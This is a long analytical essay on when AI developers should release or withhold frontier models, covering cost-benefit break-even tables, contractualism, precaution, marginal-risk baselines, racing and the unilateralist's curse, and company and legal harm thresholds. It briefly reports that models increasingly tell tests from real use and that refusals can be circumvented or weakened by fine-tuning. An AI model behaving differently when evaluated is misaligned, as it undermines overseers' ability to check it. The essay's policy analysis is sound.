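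Unlike a man-trap, an AI model has many good uses, and in most of the scenarios that worry developers, someone else has to decide to commit the crime. That attacker would deserve most of the blame. But a pharmacist who sells poison without asking questions shares the blame for a murder if there was good reason to expect one, and a developer may be in a similar position if its own tests show that a model can guide novices through making a weapon. If the harm comes from losing control of the model, there may be no attacker to share the blame.

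However, a right against risk seems to forbid far too much. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, or 1 in every 8,000 Americans, and everyone who drives adds a little to the danger. If adding to it violated the rights of everyone nearby, all driving would be wrong. Defenders of the right usually reply that a risk can be fair if the people who bear it also benefit from the practice and those who impose it take proper care. By this standard, a careful driver may have wronged nobody even after an accident, but drunk driving is wrong whether or not anyone is hurt.

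This reply makes the right less absolute but more useful. A developer that releases a model without good safeguards it has available is like the drunk driver, however large the benefits. If the developer has done everything it reasonably can, the remaining question is whether the people at risk share in the benefits. Many will, because they use AI or gain from research that depends on it, but some will not.

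Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, gives a more exact version of the idea. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To test this, contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against the act with the strongest individual complaint against forbidding it. They generally refuse to add up small gains across many people, so a slightly better holiday for each of a billion users could never outweigh one person's death.

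Contractualists have difficulty deciding whether to compare people's complaints before or after an attack. Suppose that a release adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, who could be anyone in the world. Before any attack, the release raises each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 800 million. That is around 1/100,000 of an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, and it would be odd to reject a useful technology because of it. After an attack, 10,000 people have died, and each has as strong a complaint as anyone could have. Contractualists will allow almost any release if they count complaints beforehand, but if they count them afterwards they will forbid almost everything, including bridges and vaccines, because someone eventually dies building a bridge or from a rare reaction to a vaccine.

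One solution is to discount a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victims, which is 1 in 1,000 here, rather than by each person's own chance of being one. This makes the complaint 800,000 times stronger, but still much weaker than it would be after an attack. The developer would then need a more serious reason than profit or convenience to release the model. Saving lives might be enough, because a patient who would die without the model's help in finding a treatment also has a strong complaint.

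This compromise seems about right to me as a description of how most people think about risk, though it inherits a problem.

Contractualists who refuse to add up different people's complaints have trouble explaining why a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is worse than the same chance of ten deaths. Their theory helps show which benefits can justify a risk, but it is a poor guide to how large a harm must be before special rules apply.

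### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The cost-benefit calculation and the contractualist compromise both need a probability, and for a new AI capability nobody may have a good one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a principle partly for such situations. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gave three reasons:

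- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later.
- Risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they do not.

The failure to appreciate expected losses is a reason to do cost-benefit analysis properly rather than replace it. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing 10,000 lives is easy to treat as zero, but it amounts to ten expected deaths a year. The point about delay applies to companies as well as politicians, because a release brings in revenue at once and the disaster may come years later or never. Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty goes beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes people who know that an action could have any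 of five bad outcomes but know little or nothing about the probability of each. A developer with the first model able to do some dangerous task may be in a similar position.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) added a separate principle for irreversible harm. When regulators do not know how large or likely such a harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, as an investor pays for the right to decide later whether to buy a share. For AI models, this principle applies mainly to publishing their weights.

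Sunstein is also a leading critic of broader precautionary principles. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepted weak versions such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The problem is with stronger versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes one from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". Nearly every choice does that, including doing nothing. A model that a developer withholds might have found a flaw in a hospital's software before criminals did. If the principle counts against both releasing and withholding the model, it can't help the developer decide.

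The maximin rule, under which a regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has a similar weakness. Suppose the worst result of releasing a model is an attack that kills 10,000 people, and the worst result of withholding it is that scientists respond too slowly to a natural pandemic and a million more people die. Maximin then favours release, however unlikely the pandemic is. If the regulator had not thought of the pandemic, the rule would have favoured withholding. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he found it attractive under a few conditions, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, raised the opposite concern by discussing possible "wonders", which would make people wealthier and healthier, alongside the catastrophes that regulators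 usually consider.

Sunstein's own principle is easier to defend because it covers only catastrophes and allows for the downsides of precautions. Anyone who applies it must still decide how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic and how much to give up to avoid it. When the probability of harm is unknown, one practical approach is to work out how high it would have to be to justify withholding the model, then ask whether the actual probability is likely to be higher or lower.

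### A break-even calculation

The release discussed above adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths a year. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures that took effect in March 2026, puts the current value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, so ten expected deaths cost $142 million a year. Under this test, the developer should withhold the model if immediate release is worth less than that. At a yearly chance of 1 in 100, there are 100 expected deaths a year and the break-even benefit is $1.42 billion.

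*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a sense of the uncertainty in the US health department's values. It lists a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million.

| Yearly chance of 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths a year | Break-even benefit at $14.2 million per life | Range using the health department's low and high values |
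|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $142 million a year | $66 million to $215 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $1.42 billion a year | $660 million to $2.15 billion |

The tenfold difference in probability matters more than the choice of value, which changes the result by a factor of only about three.

The benefit in this calculation is how much better off people are with the model now than they would be if the developer withheld it. Without it, they could still use older models, and vetted users might have the new one. But if 100 million people would use the model, each would have to gain only $1.42 a year to justify a 1 in 1,000 risk, and $14.20 to justify a 1 in 100 risk. On these figures, a widely useful model could easily pass at the lower risk and might well pass at the higher one.

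The same calculation gives the probability at which withholding becomes worthwhile:

break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ (deaths × value of a statistical life)

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year and the deaths of 10,000 people in an attack are valued at $142 billion. Withholding the model breaks even if the yearly chance of that attack is $10 billion ÷ $142 billion, or about 1 in 14. For an attack that kills a million people, the break-even chance is about 1 in 1,400. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify withholding a very valuable model over a recoverable harm, but for the smaller attack the yearly chance would have to be very high.

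This probably understates the harm, because it counts only deaths and leaves out injuries, economic damage and the chance that an attack starts a war. The $16 trillion estimate for Covid was based on 625,000 American deaths, or about $26 million per death with all costs included. If an attack were as costly per death, the break-even benefits would rise to about $256 million and $2.56 billion. Shulman and Thornley also suggest that preventing a death in an engineered pandemic is worth more than preventing one in traffic, just as some official guidance has recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer. The calculation also gives no extra weight to harm imposed on people who never agreed to the risk.

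Safeguards can weaken the case for withholding a model. If refusals and monitoring cut the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, also withholding the model would prevent only one expected death a year, a benefit valued at $14.2 million. The case for withholding should always rest on the risk that remains after safeguards, because the developer could have removed the rest more cheaply.

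Timing matters too if the release is irreversible. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of $1 billion a year for ten years, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, it would do $1.42 billion of expected harm in each of those years. A three-month test would show which is the case. Ignoring discounting, the developer has three options:

- If it publishes the weights at once, the expected result is 0.8 × $10 billion + 0.2 × ($10 billion − $14.2 billion), or $7.16 billion.
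- If it waits for the test and publishes only a safe model, the result is 0.8 × $9.75 billion, or $7.8 billion.
- If it offers the model through its own service at once and shuts it off should the test go badly, the result is about $7.98 billion, assuming that users gain as much from the service as from the weights.

Publishing immediately passes a simple cost-benefit test but is still the worst of the three choices. For a developer that would otherwise do so, the option to prevent harm later, in Sunstein's sense, is worth $640 million. A developer that can shut off its service already has most of that option without waiting, so it has much less reason to delay under the same uncertainty.

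### Whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

In all these figures, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. Many people would pay more to avoid the large disaster, and some regulators take the same view when they limit how often disasters may happen.

A simple way to include this aversion is to raise the number of deaths in a single event to a power greater than one. With an invented power of 1.2, an event that kills 10,000 people counts as much as about 63,000 deaths in separate events. If the yearly chance of the event is 1 in 1,000, the expected yearly loss rises from ten deaths to the equivalent of 63, and the break-even benefit rises from $142 million to about $900 million. At 1 in 100, the break-even benefit is about $9 billion. A modest change in the power changes these results a lot, and no experiment can show which power is correct.

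A strong argument against any such adjustment is that dying is no worse for a victim when thousands of others die on the same day. A regulator with a power of 1.2 would choose 60 certain deaths a year, one at a time, over a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing 10,000 people at once. In the long run, the regulator would accept six times as many deaths to avoid having them happen together, and the additional victims could reasonably demand a justification.

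The better argument for aversion is that large disasters do damage that a death count leaves out. Ten deaths spread over a year barely affect a health system, while 10,000 in a week can overwhelm it, so that patients with unrelated illnesses die as well. A large attack can also provoke a war or destroy trust in public institutions, and a society cannot learn from a long series of such events as engineers learn from car accidents. Where possible, it is better to estimate these harms directly than to account for them by raising the number of deaths to a power. Applying a multiplier to an estimate that already includes them would count them twice.

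A developer who gives extra weight to large disasters should also apply that weight to disasters a model might help prevent. If wider access would speed up the response to a natural pandemic, a power of 1.2 increases the weight of those deaths too, and the adjusted calculation could favour release more strongly than the unadjusted one.

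## What withholding costs, and whether it reduces the risk

The argument for withholding a model can fail if people lose more by waiting than they gain in safety, or if attackers can get the dangerous ability from someone else's model anyway.

### Delayed benefits

A model's medical and scientific benefits often come from the same abilities that make it dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, describes biological and chemical abilities as both leading to cures and making weapons easier to build.

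Suppose, with invented figures, that withholding a model for three months delays a new treatment by three months, and that the treatment will save 20,000 lives a year. About 5,000 people would then die because of the delay, as many as the attack in the earlier example would kill if it happened. This is probably close to an upper limit, because clinical trials, manufacturing and approval take up much of the time between a discovery and a treatment, and a model can't shorten all of them.

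Restricted access can preserve most of a benefit like this, because relatively few laboratories develop new medicines. If vetted laboratories do 90% of the relevant work, giving them access immediately cuts the loss from 5,000 lives to about 500. A developer can also release the model and hold back only the dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), filters block dangerous biological and chemical content for most people, but trusted users can get exemptions. A vetted virologist gets answers the filters would otherwise block, and most other users lose nothing they wanted.

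Vetting is less useful when the benefits are small and spread over very many people, as with tutoring, translation or help with a small firm's accounts. If 100 million people would each gain $10 a year more from the new model than from older ones, a three-month delay costs them $250 million in total. Vetting also favours established institutions, because a developer can recognise a university hospital more easily than an unknown student who would have found a surprising use for the model.

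Delays don't necessarily add up from one model to the next. If a developer holds back every model for three months, its users stay three months behind where they would have been, and fall further behind only if the delays also slow its research.

### A head start for defenders

In cybersecurity, keeping a model from everyone can make the public less safe. A model that finds software flaws helps criminals exploit them, but it also helps maintainers fix them first. Suppose criminals will have a comparable model in six months whatever the developer does. If the developer withholds its model from everyone, defenders and criminals both get this ability in six months. If it releases the model to everyone today, both get it today. If it gives the model only to defenders, they get a six-month head start to find flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them.

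Installing the fixes is often the slowest part. A large bank may take days, a small hospital may take months, and some old equipment cannot be updated at all. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who has not installed it in more danger. It therefore makes sense to start with the people who maintain widely used software, since a single fix from them can protect millions of users.

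The developer cannot give every organisation a head start without eventually giving one to criminals too. If one approved user in 10,000 would misuse the model, a group of 500 probably includes no such person, but a group of 100,000 would include about ten.

A head start helps less against biological attacks. Six months is enough to fix a lot of software but rarely enough to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for every germ that someone might design. Early access could still help with more general defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

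### Power and scrutiny inside the company

A company can still use a model it withholds from the public, and this may give it a growing advantage. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its new model doubles the speed of its research. After a year of exclusive use, the developer has made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival one, so the lead has grown from six months to eighteen. Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of AI progress as one test for its threshold on automated research, partly because rapid progress in some fields could disrupt the global balance of power.

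Restricted access spreads the advantage a little, but the developer chooses who shares it. A bank that gets the model early is better protected than its competitors, and a government with sole access could use it against other countries or its own citizens. Anthropic recommends that all developers of models past this threshold adopt internal rules and monitoring that bind even the chief executive, but it does not promise to do so itself if others don't. A short delay is less of a problem, because a developer whose exclusive use of the model doubles its speed for three months extends its lead by only three months. If it withheld the model for a long time, the developer would have to limit its own use as well.

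Outsiders also find it harder to check a model they can't use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how they make those decisions than about public releases. Companies' own rules can also be looser for internal use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the remaining risk of misuse to an acceptable level before it deploys a dangerous model externally, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. Google must still protect the weights from theft.

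A developer can invite independent testers to examine a withheld model, and it can publish what it knows. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and these also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but pointed out that they still rely largely on the company's own account, since Anthropic decides what to redact and judges its own progress.

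Gradual release has an advantage over both secrecy and immediate general access because a developer can see how the model behaves in real use, with a few hundred outside users, while the release is still easy to stop. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which makes tests before release less reliable.

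### Marginal risk and its baselines

All these costs may be worth paying if withholding a model makes a large difference to the risk. The usual measure of that difference is marginal risk, as introduced earlier:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

Both risks must refer to the same harm over the same period. Choosing the baseline is harder, and the choice can change the answer by more than a factor of ten.

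Suppose again that the harm is a biological attack that kills 5,000 people. With no AI at all, the chance of such an attack is 5 in 100,000 a year, and with the tools of 2021 it is 6 in 100,000. Today's public models have raised it to 40 in 100,000. A new model would raise it to 50 in 100,000, but a rival will release an equally dangerous model in three months. If the developer withholds its model, the yearly rate is 40 in 100,000 for three months and 50 in 100,000 for the other nine, so the chance this year is 47.5 in 100,000. These figures are invented, and they assume that two equally dangerous models are no worse than one.

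| Baseline | Yearly chance in the baseline | Chance added by the release | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 in 100,000 | 45 in 100,000 | 2.25 |
| Tools of 2021 | 6 in 100,000 | 44 in 100,000 | 2.2 |
| Today's public models | 40 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Today's models and the rival's release | 47.5 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 | 0.125 |

The same release looks eighteen times as dangerous in the first row as in the last. If the forecast about the rival is correct, the last row is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it compares the two futures the developer can bring about. The first row shows how much danger AI has added altogether, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to regulate the whole industry.

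*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the no-AI baseline to language models. It first estimates the risk without them from historical rates, case studies and expert advice, and then estimates what they add. According to the paper, the method works differently for loss of control, which has no such baseline because people cannot lose control of an AI system that does not exist.

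Companies measure a model's added risk against different baselines, sometimes within one policy. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. But when its safety advisers judge whether safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A model could therefore cross the threshold because it helps novices much more than the 2021 tools did, and then seem to need weaker safeguards because other companies' models help just as much. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

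*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found that they did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they meant. It recommends that developers do so. A reader who sees only that a release adds "little marginal risk" can't tell whether the model is harmless or merely no worse than other dangerous models.

### When a rival's model makes no difference

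The last row of the table relies on the assumption that the second dangerous model adds nothing to the risk from the first. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, looked at when this would be true. For deliberate misuse, they identified three conditions:

- Attackers know that the rival's model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

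Each condition can fail. An attacker might not know about the rival's model, especially if nobody has published its dangerous abilities. The rival's model might be open-weight and need expensive computers and some skill to run, while the developer's service works in a browser. Two models might also be more useful together than either alone, if one is better at planning an experiment and the other at correcting mistakes.

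For accidents and loss of control, the assumption is usually wrong. When more people use badly protected models, more people could get dangerous health advice, whichever company supplies it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. If a second model independently has the same chance, the total risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second developer has almost doubled the risk, so the first model's existence doesn't excuse releasing the second.

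*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint using the example of a laboratory that does dangerous research on viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten such laboratories already exist and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a month is about 9.6%, and an eleventh laboratory raises it to about 10.5%. That increase of about 0.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1 point the laboratory would add if it were the only one. A correct calculation of marginal risk therefore supports the post's conclusion in this case, even though the post treats the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse. The excuse works only when one source of danger can replace another, and the eleventh laboratory doesn't replace any of the other ten.

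Even then, the result may be too lenient, because every company can make the same argument at once. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all the operators liable. Meta's 2025 policy has a similar problem, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had models that could each make the catastrophe possible, neither model would be essential, so neither would reach the threshold.

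A developer also has to judge its rival's model correctly. It may overestimate what the model can do or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret, and both mistakes make release seem more justified. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It was unlikely to be more certain about a rival's model than about its own.

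The comparison can also go out of date, because an open-weight model that adds little risk at release may add much more a year later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with strong reasoning. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around the model's refusals, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

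### What companies promise about their competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They thought this unusual, since it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because another airline has had more fatal crashes.

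OpenAI's 2025 policy has the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its safeguards could still end up only slightly more protective than those of the least careful developer.

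Under its April 2026 policy, Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable by considering how well its safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what abilities and safeguards other public models have, and how often related events have happened and how severe they were. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It also warns that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

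Anthropic's position has changed the most. Many read its first policy, in 2023, as a promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, except in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause and divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what others do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

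Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, it thought one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models against the most capable state hackers.

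The July 2026 version still restricts Anthropic's use of marginal risk. If the company believes that the industry is creating high risk, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

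Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

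Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. They also do not cover a model that could help novices make biological weapons but cannot automate research. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

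The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to think it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not honour. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

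### Small steps and lone pauses

Small additions to the risk can accumulate even if every company follows a rule limiting marginal risk. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, and each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the current risk. After twenty releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is about 6.7 times as high (1.1²⁰), or roughly 1 in 1,500 a year. Williams and colleagues also describe a more sudden version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and several others quickly lower theirs in response.

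A fixed baseline would prevent this. If developers measured every release against the tools of 2021 and agreed on a limit for the total, enough small steps would reach it. A limit of 1 in 2,500 a year, for example, would stop the process after fourteen releases. But somebody would have to decide which developer must stop, and no company can enforce a limit on the others. Anthropic believes outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers need to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

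Without such a body, a careful company that pauses alone may make matters worse. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful system. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the careful company finishes first and 3% if the careless one does. The careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3%, or 1.8%. A pause would let the careful company improve its safeguards and halve its own risk to 0.5%, but would also make it less likely to finish first.

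| Careful company's chance of finishing first | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 60%, without a pause | 1.8% |
| 55%, after a pause | 1.625% |
| 48%, after a pause | 1.8% |
| 40%, after a pause | 2.0% |

In this example, the pause reduces overall risk if the careful company keeps more than a 48% chance of finishing first. A short pause by a company with a clear lead would probably meet that condition, while a long one in a close race might not. This result is consistent with Anthropic's promise to delay if it is ahead, but it does not show that every pause in a close race would be a mistake.

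The argument warrants caution for two reasons. Nearly every developer can see itself as the careful one, and each profits from concluding that it should carry on. The argument also supports continued research more strongly than it supports release. A company can keep a dangerous model off the market and go on developing the next one, although it loses revenue that would have paid for the research.

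A lone pause might also persuade others to act. Williams and Freund thought it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment would not cause the same reaction. But they had already doubted that the company would pause. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others go ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen. The evidence on both sides is therefore mostly conjecture.

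### One optimistic developer is enough

A developer may release a dangerous model even if every developer is careful and cares only about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem, which arises whenever several people can each take an action that affects everyone. If the action is harmful, most of them may realise this and hold back, but one person who misjudges it is enough to cause the harm. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one will.

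Suppose five developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any one of them would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net benefit independently and publishes if the estimate is positive. On a scale where a typical error in these estimates is 1, the true net benefit is −1. With normally distributed errors, each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is a good idea. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

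1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58

So the weights probably get out, even though each developer had an 84% chance of judging correctly. The chance that they get out is about 29% with two developers, 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example of such a decision. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm. Bostrom and colleagues did not claim to know whether the magazine was wrong. But once it had published, the governments' decisions to keep the secret no longer mattered. Published weights can't be recalled either, so the problem is worst for them.

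AI developers differ from the people in the model in two ways. Their errors are not independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. This makes it less likely that exactly one of them is mistaken, but more likely that they all are. They also make money from releases, which pushes their estimates upwards. If this raised each developer's chance of a wrong decision to 30%, the chance that at least one of five released its model would be 83%, assuming independent errors.

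Developers could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before anyone decides, although the evidence may itself be dangerous to share. They could also be more cautious individually. A developer about to publish should ask why the others have not. If they had the same opportunity and held back, they probably saw reasons against it, and the developer's own estimate of the benefit may be the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much to adjust for this when estimates are typically off by 1 and true benefits vary around zero by about as much. Each developer should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two developers, or above 1 when there are four.

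*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, takes this reply further. It considers fifteen people who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper and whose first impressions are right 75% of the time. If they simply follow their impressions, a harmful paper has about a 99% chance of being published. If they reason correctly about what the others' silence means, each person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, and that chance falls to a little over 40%. But a beneficial paper then has about an 18% chance of going unpublished. Voting works much better than either approach, because the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

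Companies are unlikely to let their competitors vote on their products, and competition law may restrict what they can agree among themselves. A regulator could play a similar role by collecting each developer's evidence and making one decision for all of them, but it would have to avoid giving every developer a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem is reversed when each member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group takes too few good actions. Requiring every developer to agree that a model is safe before it goes on sale would have the same effect.

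### How much time withholding buys

Another developer will probably match a withheld model eventually, so withholding usually only delays attackers' access to its abilities. The delay ends when attackers can get a comparable ability with weak safeguards or none. A comparable open-weight model will almost certainly end it, though a rival's well-protected service may not. The best open-weight models are currently some months behind the best closed ones, so a leading developer can expect the delay to last about that long.

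Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that, without safeguards, would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The model's benefits are worth $1 billion a year. Someone else will publish a comparable model in three, six or twelve months.

| Time until a comparable open-weight model appears | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Benefits lost by waiting |
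|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 | $250 million |
| 6 months | 2.5 | $500 million |
| 12 months | 5 | $1 billion |

In every row, waiting costs $200 million for each expected death it avoids. This ratio doesn't depend on the length of the delay, because once the other model appears, its users get the benefits as well as the risks. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss withholding just because a rival will catch up in three months, since a delay that short costs little, even though it also avoids little harm.

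Keeping the model from everyone costs $200 million per death avoided, far above the $14.2 million standard used earlier. The cost falls below that standard if the developer keeps the weights private but sells access, with safeguards that stop nine attacks out of ten and leave users 95% of the benefits. Over a year, this would give up $50 million in benefits and avoid 4.5 expected deaths, at about $11 million each. This protection, too, lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

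Preparing during the delay may prevent more deaths than the delay itself. If six months of warning allowed health authorities to halve the danger for the following four years, they would avoid another ten expected deaths, compared with 2.5 from the delay alone. A developer that withholds a model and keeps the reason secret gives up most of this benefit, because the authorities need to know what is coming to prepare for it.

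The time available could be longer or shorter than the general gap between open and closed models suggests. Rivals cannot train their models on the answers of a model they have never been able to use, so withholding may slow them down. Open-weight developers who filter dangerous biology out of their training data may lag further behind in that field than in programming. But if a developer announces that its model can do something new, rivals learn that it is possible, and a theft of the weights would end the delay at once.

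How much time withholding a model gains also depends on how far ahead its developer is. A leading company can delay wide access to its model's capabilities until the best open-weight models catch up, but a company whose model is only as capable as an open-weight model already in circulation gains almost no time.

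## How companies and laws define the harm, and what follows from it

A company that promises to withhold dangerous models and a legislature that regulates them must each decide which harms to cover. Their thresholds range from about 50 people killed or seriously injured to harm on the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, though several of the most important documents contain no figure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident.

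In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe harms that AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The term therefore covers both existential and recoverable harm, and Anthropic attaches no number of deaths to it. The policy gives a concrete benchmark only for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as Covid-19. Ord put Covid-19's death toll at more than 25 million, which is half a million times OpenAI's lower threshold.

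Google distinguishes "severe" harm from lesser "significant" harm but gives no figure for either. The glossary in its April 2026 policy is circular, because it explains the two levels of capability only by the harm they might lead to.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, focuses its August 2025 policy on weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism that could kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Meta's 2025 policy instead lists specific catastrophes, such as high-impact biological weapons becoming available to more people.

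California became the first American state to put a definition into force when its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) gives the same definition for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

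The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk". This is a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either through a model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice helps companies comply and requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

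| Text | Harm it covers | What crossing the line requires |
|---|---|---|
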